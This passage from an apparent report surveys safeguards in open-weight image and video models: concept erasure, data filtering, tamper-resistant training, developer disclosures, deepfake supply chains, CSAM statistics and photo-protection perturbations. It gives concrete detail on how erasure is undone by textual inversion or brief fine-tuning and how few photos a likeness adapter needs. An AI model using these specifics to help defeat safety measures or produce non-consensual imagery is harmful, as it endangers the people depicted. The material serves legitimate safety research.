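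The researchers therefore tried other inputs on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one of ten objects or three art styles erased. One test was textual inversion, which leaves the weights unchanged and uses gradients to search for an artificial "word" that makes the model draw the concept. In another, the original model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, which was 78% for the original model.

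| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x (text-related layers only) | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u (other layers) | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
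| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven concept-erasure methods appear to work when tested with an ordinary prompt, but textual inversion brings a model edited with UCE almost back to the original model's score. The methods that best resist textual inversion also do the most damage to unrelated concepts, so developers who want people to use their model will be reluctant to adopt them.

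Textual inversion may exaggerate how much of a concept survived. People normally use it to teach a model something new from example pictures, so some of the 71% could reflect new learning. In another test, which used no example pictures, Lu and colleagues added a little extra noise after each denoising step, ran the model several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 31% of these pictures for ESD-x and 22% for UCE, but in only 1% for STEREO, a method that searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them. The test with a half-finished picture helps diagnose what an erased model retains, but it is an unrealistic attack because it requires the original model, and anyone who has that doesn't need the erased one.

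### What brief fine-tuning brings back

Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that this can accidentally restore an erased concept, even when the new training images seem unrelated to it.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested this on a larger set of methods. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on ten other concepts in turn, with 50 generated pictures for each. For golf balls, the ten ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. The researchers used a classifier to remove any picture that showed the erased concept, so the model couldn't relearn it directly from the new data. These are some of the results in the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, again as the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found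 the concept, before and after fine-tuning:

| Erased concept | Original model | ESD | MACE | Receler | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 4 | 1 → 11 |
| Dog | 100 | 18 → 100 | 28 → 49 | 0 → 22 | 0 → 5 |
| Van Gogh's style | 98 | 8 → 44 | not tested | 0 → 13 | 31 → 53 |
| Nudity | 95 | 24 → 73 | 16 → 70 | 0 → 61 | not tested |

Some methods did resist. UCE kept dogs out almost completely, but it did poorly against textual inversion in the tests by Lu and colleagues, so resisting one attack doesn't guarantee resisting another. Nudity, the concept that matters most for abuse, returned under every method in the table. George and colleagues still count MACE and Receler as having resisted, because their definition of a revival also requires the pictures to match the prompt about as well as the original model's did, and these pictures didn't. That definition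 is too lenient for a safeguard against sexual imagery, which has failed if the model produces nude pictures, even ones that match the prompt poorly.

The evidence that newer models behave the same way is weaker. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used UCE to suppress unsafe content in FLUX.1 [schnell], an open-weight model from 2024, and then fine-tuned the model on anime drawings. People judged 11 of 50 pictures unsafe before the edit, 3 after it and 7 after fine-tuning. With so few pictures, the rise from 3 to 7 could be chance. The same experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is harder to interpret, because the model's safety filter blanked out seven pictures before full fine-tuning and none afterwards. Some of the increase in unsafe pictures may therefore be pictures the filter had been hiding.

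Deliberate relearning is faster than the fine-tuning described above, which was harmless in intent. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that as few as 20 training steps on harmful pictures can largely restore what erasure had suppressed. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack designed to reverse erasure by fine-tuning, along with a new erasure method that withstands it better. On its own, concept erasure is best seen as a way to protect ordinary users from explicit pictures they didn't ask for.

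### The Stable Diffusion 2 case

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept by removing the relevant pictures from the training data. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Stability AI had trained the 1.x models on web pictures with little filtering, but for 2.0 it removed those that an automatic classifier had scored as adult content.

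For each generation, Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions on Civitai, a site where users share models and LoRA adapters, and how many of them carried a sexual-content tag. The last two columns below follow from their counts and the ratios they give between tagged and untagged models.

| Generation | Adult content in the training data | Sexual-content models | Other models (approximate) | Sexual-content share |
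|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 930 | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 28,000 | 41% |

Most of the fall in sexual-content models, from 37,075 to 186, reflects the general unpopularity of Stable Diffusion 2. Sexual-content models became about 200 times rarer, but all other models also became about 80 times rarer, so the share of sexual-content models only halved.

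The filter may have caused version 2.0's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people abandoned it because it couldn't produce sexual content. Others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which a filter for adult content doesn't explain. Version 2 also had a different text encoder. The comparison is a correlation across three product generations that differed in many ways, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that architecture and community preferences may have contributed. Their account of Stable Diffusion XL is partly inferred, because its technical report doesn't specify how much adult content was in the training data.

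Anyone who wanted sexual content in late 2022 could also stay with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The case therefore shows only that people don't bother to repair a filtered model when an unfiltered one of similar quality is available, not what they would do if every good model were filtered.

Filtering can also fail. Alibaba's technical report for the video model Wan 2.1 has one sentence about removing inappropriate training data. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of it for ten families of video models, and the Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of the sexual-content results, compared with 41% of the other results. Alibaba didn't answer their questions about how the filter worked, so outsiders can't tell whether it was too lenient or users trained the ability to generate sexual content back in.

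### A controlled test of data filtering

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained from scratch with and without a filter that removes pictures of children. This avoids the confusion of comparing different products. Child-safety organisations recommend such filtering for training sets that include adult sexual content. Removing only known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is not enough, because a model can combine concepts that it has only seen separately.

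For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in for abuse material, a child wearing glasses. They measured how many attempts a user needs to get such a picture. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 94% of the time. A good defence for a closed model makes the number of attempts needed very large. That isn't enough for an open-weight model. Creţu and colleagues argue that the defence should also make adapting the model about as expensive as training a new one.

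The filter met neither standard. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions in a training set of billions. Models trained on the filtered data were still very likely to produce the stand-in within 12 prompts, although the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, a filtered model needed about as many prompts as an unfiltered one. Fine-tuning also succeeded on models whose training data contained no children at all, so a better detector wouldn't solve the problem.

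The filter also made prompts for a playground work less well and made the models less likely to draw young women when asked for a "woman" or "mother". Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. A broader filter can do more against direct prompting. They point to an earlier model trained without any pictures of people, whose developers couldn't get it to draw a person. Few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

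It is fair to say that no safeguard stops a determined person with a modest budget. Glasses may be an easy test, though, because they are common in photographs of faces. Filtering probably still limits everyone else, since an unmodified filtered model is less useful for abuse and many people will never modify one. But modification can do harm even if it is rare, because one person can fine-tune a model and upload the result for people who lack the skill to modify one themselves.

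Results from language models suggest why images are a hard case for filtering. Casper and colleagues report that removing a whole technical field from the training text can leave a lasting gap in what a model can do, while removing simpler things, such as toxic language, doesn't. A model needs a lot of text to relearn a technical field. Image models, however, can learn a new face or object from a few pictures, so they can also relearn a visual concept that a filter removed.

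### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Several groups have tried to make weights resistant to fine-tuning, which they call immunisation. IMMA, an early method for image models from 2024, repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated attack works poorly. This blocks relearning but makes the model worse at harmless subjects.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, kept IMMA's alternation between two goals but dropped the simulated attack. One step is ordinary training on safe pictures, to preserve the model's quality. The other uses harmful pictures x_m with captions c_m and reduces the loss

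L = −‖ε_θ(x_m, c_m, t) − ε‖² + β Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − nⱼ‖²

The first term rewards bad noise predictions for harmful pictures. On its own, it can leave useful information about the concept in the network's inner layers, where later fine-tuning could recover it. The second term is meant to destroy that information by pushing the activations zⱼ of each layer j towards random noise nⱼ with the same mean and variance. This step changes only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture.

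Abdalla and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth, using 20 pictures that the defence had not seen. A model treated with ESD relearned Van Gogh's style by step 100. The GIFT model produced no Van Gogh style until about step 600, and after that it mostly copied the training pictures and ignored the prompt. When the target was sexual content, the GIFT model still produced noisy or failed pictures after 2,500 steps, though it could learn harmless subjects. It also resisted an attack with a LoRA adapter.

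These results are promising, but the attack was small. The evidence on sexual content is mainly sample pictures. Training for 2,500 steps on the same 20 pictures is also a less serious threat than it sounds, and a real attacker would add more pictures, as Creţu and colleagues did in their fine-tuning test (Abdalla worked on both papers). GIFT also handles only one concept at a time and needs a representative set of harmful pictures, which a developer can't lawfully assemble for CSAM.

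ResAlign, the method of Li and colleagues, does simulate fine-tuning. Its goal is to minimise

L_harm(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

Here L_harm is low when the model is bad at generating harmful images, R measures how far its behaviour on harmless prompts has drifted from the original model's, and θ_FT is the model's weights after fine-tuning. The bracketed term measures how much harmful ability fine-tuning restores.

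The difficulty is to work out how a change in θ today would alter θ_FT many steps later. Tracking every step would take far too much memory. Li and colleagues assume instead that brief fine-tuning ends close to where it began, and treat θ_FT as the weights θ′ that minimise

L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

This is a compromise between fitting the new data and staying near θ. It lets the software estimate the gradient from the end point alone, in about five short rounds of calculation. In effect, the method looks for a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the harmful ability. Ordinary erasure may leave the weights in a steep region, which would explain why harmless training undoes it so easily.

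The main test was 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless pictures from the DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB collections. The prompts were chosen because they tend to produce sexual pictures, and the table shows the percentage of the resulting pictures that a detector flagged as sexual. The detector flagged 36% of those from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
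|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

Most of the benefit came from varying the simulated fine-tuning. With a single fixed simulation, 18.3% of pictures were sexual after fine-tuning on DreamBench++, not much better than the 22.7% without any simulation. Varying the data cut this to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well cut it to 1.9%. The simulations had at most 30 steps, but the resistance lasted through tests of up to 500 steps. Stable Diffusion XL's rate rose from 3.3% to between 4% and 6% after LoRA fine-tuning. Treating Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes only about an hour on one data-centre GPU and slightly reduces picture quality.

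But this is mainly a defence against accidents. When Li and colleagues mixed sexual pictures into the fine-tuning data, every method got worse as the proportion rose. Once a fifth of the data was sexual, most of the older methods produced sexual images almost as often as the unmodified model. ResAlign produced clearly fewer, but the ResAlign paper describes perfect resistance to harmful data as very difficult and perhaps impossible, because an attacker can always teach the model the missing ability as if it were new.

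Most published tests also don't include an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. *One Step to the Side* (2026) surveys 15 recent defences against malicious fine-tuning of AI models in general and finds that they share a weakness such an attacker can exploit.

### What developers report doing

Black Forest Labs has published more about its safeguards than most developers of open-weight image models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) lists two that become part of the weights. The company filtered pornography and known child sexual abuse material out of the training data, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats online child abuse imagery. It then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, whether generated from text prompts or uploaded photographs. Its other measures,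 such as filters and labels that record a picture's origin, depend on whoever runs the model.

Before releasing the five FLUX.2 open-weight models, the company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test them with about 3,800 prompts designed to produce abusive pictures. Human reviewers classified the results. The suppression training had cut the number of prompts that succeeded by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models, and the released models produced abusive pictures less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models. The small [klein] models, which are the easiest to run at home, did best.

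The reported differences between models are large, and they concern the people most likely to misuse a model casually. But Black Forest Labs reports failure rates only relative to the worst model in the comparison, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell how often FLUX.2 fails. The company acknowledges that the evaluation couldn't directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRA adapters, though it expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models. That may be true, but the suppression training sounds similar to methods that failed to resist fine-tuning in published research, and the company hasn't released enough detail for anyone to check.

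Developers of video models report far less. Kamachee and colleagues examined the English-language reports and licences of ten popular open-weight video model families and wrote to every developer. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, and their reply was brief.

| Safeguard against sexual abuse imagery | Developers that report it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | 2 (Wan 2.x in one sentence, CogVideoX by email) |
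| Suppression or tamper-resistance training | 0 |
| Tests for sexual content | 2 (Cosmos in its report, CogVideoX by email) |
| Tests after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| A mention of NCII in the licence | 5 |

The most common measure is the licence clause, which is also the easiest to ignore. Some of the ten may have taken other measures without documenting them, and some may have published details in other languages.

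The missing fine-tuning tests would be fairly easy to run. The main attack in the ResAlign study took 200 training steps, a trivial amount of computing for a company that has just trained an image or video model. OpenAI has already run harmful fine-tuning tests before a release, on its open-weight language model gpt-oss.

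## How are released models used to fake real people?

Someone who wants a fake picture of a classmate or a celebrity may need no technical skill at all, because other people have already adapted a model for the purpose. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain with five stages:

1. A developer trains a base model and publishes its weights.
2. A hosting site, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores the files and makes them easy to find.
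3. Modifiers fine-tune the base model to produce sexual content or the likeness of a particular person. They upload their variants to the same sites, where other people can download them and modify them again.
4. The operator of an application puts a variant behind a simple website or app. The customer supplies a photograph and never handles a model file.
5. Users spread the pictures through social media, messaging services and other sites.

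Someone with a suitable computer can skip the fourth stage. Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and hosting sites as the bottlenecks, because a small number of them supply everyone in the later stages.

Customers of such an application have no more control over the model than customers of a mainstream closed service, but the operator has the weights and can leave out every filter. Released weights can therefore enable abuse even by people who never download them.

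This supply chain took shape quickly after the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. People had long made fake nude pictures with photo-editing software, and since 2017 with early AI tools, but the work took skill or the results were unconvincing. At first, most people who misused Stable Diffusion this way depicted celebrities. DreamBooth, published that September, needed only three to five photographs of a person, which put private individuals at risk too. Volunteers then built interfaces that needed no programming. By September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic intimate imagery were attracting more than 24 million unique visitors a month, according to an analysis by the research company Graphika that Kamachee and colleagues cite. Visitor counts don't measure how many images were made, but this traffic suggests that simple applications bring the work of a few modifiers to many more people.

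Hosting sites can also do part of the work for people who modify models. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 LoRA adapters through its site in 2024. That total covers adapters for every subject and style, and most of them may be harmless.

### Variants that depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used public data from Civitai to count the model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that the tag almost always meant a photorealistic likeness of a real person. There were 34,439 of these variants, and people downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were LoRA adapters.

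The tag is misleading about who the subjects are. More than 1,000 variants also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The 100 most popular variants account for only about a tenth of all downloads, so demand extends well beyond a few stars.

The uploaders were a smaller group of 2,804. Half had shared only one variant each, but one account had uploaded 975. Money was probably not the main motive, at least on the site itself, where tips for all these variants totaled about $1,500.

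For the second measurement, Hawkins and colleagues searched Hugging Face and Civitai for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They excluded rarely downloaded models and plain copies of a base model, and kept only LoRA adapters from Civitai. They read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 models and labelled by hand those meant to depict an identifiable person, including people named only through a character they play.

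| Base model | Site | Variants examined | Variants of real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| FLUX | Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14% |
| FLUX | Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

Of the more than 2,000 variants of real people, 96% depicted women, and these accounted for 98% of the group's downloads on Civitai. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign in any description that the person depicted had consented.

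The percentages in the table are more accurate for the sample than for the sites as a whole. An earlier study counted more than 100,000 Stable Diffusion variants on Civitai, and most uploaders evidently don't name the base model in the title.

Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44% of the FLUX adapters in the sample depicted real people. FLUX variants of real people were downloaded about 722,000 times on Civitai in five months, nearly as many as the 759,000 downloads of Stable Diffusion variants over two years. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to better pictures and cheaper customisation. Part of it may also come from people remaking adapters they already had for a popular new base model, since an adapter normally works only with the base model it was trained for. Some of the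 new uploads therefore probably depict people who were already targets.

Making a variant takes little material. Some of the most popular ones used about 200 pictures of the person, but many uploaders reported using as few as 20. One tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a high-end gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Hawkins and colleagues didn't test these figures from uploaders and tutorials, but they are plausible because a LoRA adapter has so few numbers to learn. Reference-based editing has since reduced the requirement further. Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026) cites an Internet Watch Foundation finding that many models can produce abusive imagery from a single photograph.

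A likeness of a real person isn't necessarily sexual, and the study can't show how often people used these variants to make NCII. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no pictures. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders good reason to avoid explicit tags, so the share of variants that people used for sexual imagery is probably much higher than the tags suggest. In the hand-labelled sample, 257 variants were both sexual and of a real person, and most of those people were adult performers.

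The counts also predate Civitai's May 2025 ban on variants of real people. A year later, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms often associated with abusive imagery and found more than 29,000 models. A match is weak evidence against any single model, since one of the terms was "realistic", but the total suggests that the supply of suspicious variants remained large.

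### Which video models people use for sexual content

Kamachee and colleagues argue that open-weight video models are now repeating the history of image models. To test this, they selected all ten general-purpose video model families on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before October 8, 2025.

They then looked for places where they could count how often people used each model family. Most of the 50 or more websites, apps and chat groups they examined gave no usable numbers, so they used six Reddit forums (three that allow sexual content and three general ones), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models. For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means the family is over-represented in sexual content. Wan 2.x had 40.1% of the results in the sexual forums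 and 15.8% in the general ones, for a ratio of 2.54.

| Model family | Mentions on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |
| The other six | 0 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.85 | 0.61 (one family only) |

Kamachee and colleagues name the first four families as disproportionately used for sexual content, but the evidence is consistent only for Wan 2.x. Its low ratio in the last column is weak evidence against disproportionate use, because Wan 2.x accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos. Even if it had made every sexual video, its ratio would have been only 1.10. HunyuanVideo's ratio of 1.48 in the same column comes from making 4.9% of the sexual videos and 3.3% of the non-sexual ones. LTX-Video is over-represented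 in sexual content by one measure but almost absent from it by another.

Search results are a rough proxy for abuse. Kamachee and colleagues assume that models often used for sexual content are also often used for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They had little choice, because searching for NCII itself raises legal and ethical problems. But much sexual content depicts no real person, so a model could be popular for making such content without often being used for NCII.

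The searches are also imprecise. The search term for one model family, "Cosmos", is an ordinary word, so posts about outer space could inflate its share of the non-sexual results. The counts from Civitai rely on the site's filter to separate sexual from other material. The comparison also leaves out image generators that people use with extra software to make videos, although these produce a substantial fraction of AI videos online. As with the decline in sexual variants of Stable Diffusion 2, a difference between models may have several causes, and Wan 2.x might lead because it makes better videos.

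The data show fairly well that results in the sexual forums were concentrated in two model families, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, which accounted for 86% of them. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the choices of a few developers affect most of the sexual video that people make with open-weight models.

### Discovered abuse material and its prevalence

The best-documented figures on AI-generated CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation, which has legal permission to view and assess it. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 8,029 criminal images and videos from 491 reports in 2025. The foundation received 193 such reports in 2024.

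The Internet Watch Foundation announced in October 2026 that analysts had found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*). The counts were 6,310 and 4,512, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). These figures cover only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026), so they are not comparable with the 8,029 images and videos.

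| AI-generated material assessed as criminal | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not included |

The figure of 7,000 follows from the foundation's two-year total of 15,036 images and videos. The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, so the 40% rise in 2026 is measured against a low year. Even so, if analysts keep finding images at the same rate, 2026 will easily exceed both earlier years.

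The growth in video is much larger. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) puts it at 26,385%, while its *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) had given 26,362%, based on a slightly lower first count. Neither percentage is very informative, because both start from 13 videos. The severity of the videos is more informative, with 65% in the gravest legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images from 2025 for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

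AI-generated material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material, of which about 1 in 635 involved realistic AI imagery.

These figures all count discovered material, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* warns against treating them as a measure of global prevalence. They depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. Analysts can't see files on private devices or in encrypted exchanges, so the true amount is probably much greater. The number of images is also a poor guide to the number of children, because some creators generate large sets that depict the same child, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains.

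Other hotline figures also need careful interpretation. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues. The reports also cover other forms of exploitation, such as grooming guides. In Britain, children can report sexual images of themselves to a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these may involve ordinary image editing. The rise could also mean that more children know about the service.

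Surveys come closer to measuring prevalence, but their questions are often broad. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. Neither figure measures the share of teenagers who have been depicted, since hundreds of pupils can hear about the same incident. The figures also don't distinguish between deepfakes made with open-weight models and those made with closed ones.

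### Evidence that offenders prefer open-weight models

In *Harm without limits*, the Internet Watch Foundation describes open-source systems (meaning open-weight models) as "the tool of choice for offenders" who make CSAM. Offenders can run them without moderation or logging and train them on existing abuse material. Analysts have seen forum users warn each other against cloud services because the operator might keep identifying records. Some forums ban people who try to use such services.

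Analysts have also found the adapted models on offer, including 202 on one dark-web forum in December 2025. Some were trained to reproduce the likenesses of identified abuse victims and child actors. Some of the victims are now adults, and new images of them keep appearing years after the abuse ended.

The jump in videos also coincided with the release of several open-weight video models in 2025. Analysts report that offenders took up these models immediately, and the foundation says the models may have contributed to the rise. The inference is reasonable but rests on timing and analysts' observations. The foundation does not record whether individual offenders moved from still images to video.

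The forum evidence is strong for the people it describes, but they are technically capable and unusually concerned about anonymity, so their preferences may not be typical. A teenager who targets a classmate is more likely to use whatever application is easiest, and the mass misuse of xAI's Grok in the winter of 2025–26 involved a closed model. The foundation reports that single applications now combine functions that used to require several tools, so users need less expertise. Many of these applications may still run on open-weight models, but customers usually can't tell.

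### Fraud and political deception

Modern image generators make pictures realistic enough to deceive people. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports for the research group Epoch AI that American adults correctly identified 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. The result covers image generators in general, so it provides little evidence about whether released weights make deception easier.

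Released weights probably matter less for fraud and political campaigns than for sexual imagery. The main closed services try to block nudity, which a classifier can recognise in the picture itself. A picture made for a fraud or a political campaign may look harmless, such as one of a damaged parcel or two politicians at dinner. The harm comes from the false claim that accompanies it, which the image service may never see. Released weights still help someone who wants a politician's likeness that a closed service refuses to draw, or who wants to leave no record.

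The data from Hawkins and colleagues suggest that few people sought political likenesses on Civitai. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity variants, 46 depicted people from film and television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers, 13 internet personalities and 2 mixed groups. None primarily depicted a politician. This doesn't rule out political use, because an organised campaign would need only one adapter and would have no reason to publish it.

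Tracing a particular fake to an open-weight model is rarely possible. Image files sometimes contain metadata that names the model and adapters, but the Internet Watch Foundation notes that people can often remove it. The traces that a decoder leaves in the pixels may narrow the search to models with the same autoencoder, but these can include closed models.

Public cases show that it can be hard to identify the model behind a fake. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, posted invented pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, which other people then shared without explanation. The source is known because Higgins said he had made them with Midjourney, a closed model. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. The police didn't identify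 the software, which may not have been a diffusion model.

The operator of a closed service can search its logs and announce what it finds, but nobody can do the same for a model that runs on a private computer. A list of fraud and political cases in which the tool was confirmed would therefore tend to understate the role of open-weight models, by an unknown amount.

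## Can people protect their pictures from being edited?

People can add a protective perturbation to a photograph before they post it, a faint change calculated to make diffusion models fail when they edit the photograph or learn from it. It can work well against a known model, but it loses much of its effect if the editor cleans the picture, adapts the model or switches to another one. Developers can also build protection into the weights, which has worked better in published tests, but only if nobody replaces the protected part with an unprotected one.

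### Moving the latent with a faint change

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced the method known as PhotoGuard. Its simpler version attacks only the encoder. Software looks for the change δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x is the photograph, E is the encoder, and z_target is the latent of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one. Salman and colleagues set ε to 16/255, so no colour value changes by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The software repeats four operations, 200 times in their tests:

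1. It encodes the current picture and measures how far the latent is from z_target.
2. It computes the gradient of that distance for every colour value in the picture.
3. It moves each colour value a small, fixed amount in the direction that reduces the distance.
4. It trims any total change that exceeds ε.

A simplified example shows why this works much better than random noise. Suppose one number in the latent depends equally on the 192 colour values in an 8 by 8 block, and raising any of them by 1 raises that number by g. If the software raises all 192 by ε, the latent number rises by 192εg. If it raises or lowers each by ε at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the latent number typically moves by √192 · εg, or about 14εg. The coordinated change is therefore about 14 times as effective, although each colour value changes by the same amount in both cases. In a real encoder the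 sensitivities vary in size and sign, but the gradient shows which way to change each colour value.

The encoder attack leaves the prompt working. In one example, Salman and colleagues took a photograph of two men watching tennis and asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 to turn it into a wedding picture. With the protected photograph, the model still produced two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. PhotoGuard's stronger version therefore attacks the whole editing process, f, and minimises

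‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²

where x_target is the picture the edit should produce, such as a grey image. The wedding suits then disappeared. But this version needs gradients through many runs of the denoiser, which took more memory than a 40 GB data-centre GPU had. Salman and colleagues got round this by calculating gradients through only a few denoising steps.

Researchers compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of unprotected ones. A larger difference between the two sets indicates better protection, so a higher FID and a lower PSNR are better here.

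| Change added to the picture | FID | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 19.2 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder only | 130.6 | 14.9 |
| PhotoGuard, whole process | 167.6 | 13.6 |

FID is imprecise with so few pictures, and even random noise scores 83, though it has little effect on the edits. But the methods rank in the same order on both measures and in the sample pictures.

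### Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Other early tools tried to stop people from fine-tuning a model on someone's pictures. Glaze and Mist, both from 2023, are meant to keep models from learning an artist's style. Both attack the encoder, so that it maps an artwork to a latent that decodes to a picture in another style (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*). Mist can also attack the denoiser.

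Anti-DreamBooth, also from 2023, is meant to prevent fake pictures of a particular person. It attacks the denoiser by looking for a δ that increases

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖²

where z_t is the latent of the protected picture with noise added. Training reduces this same error, so the perturbation makes the person's photographs harder to learn from. By 2024, people had downloaded style-protection tools more than a million times.

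Although these methods have different targets, most of their effect seems to come from the autoencoder. In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied nine protection methods to photographs of faces, and all nine moved the latents further than random noise of the same strength did. They then fine-tuned a model on a single protected picture until it had memorised it. The model reproduced the distorted latent about as accurately as an undistorted one. So the denoiser had no trouble learning from protected pictures, but it learned the distorted latents. Someone who repairs the autoencoder can therefore undo much of the protection.

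### Why the editor has the last move

Public weights make this kind of protection practical. Defenders can run the encoder on their own computers and calculate exact gradients. PhotoGuard's encoder version takes about 12 seconds a picture. Without the weights, defenders would have to estimate the gradients from thousands of trial edits. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of doing this through a commercial service at more than $50 a picture.

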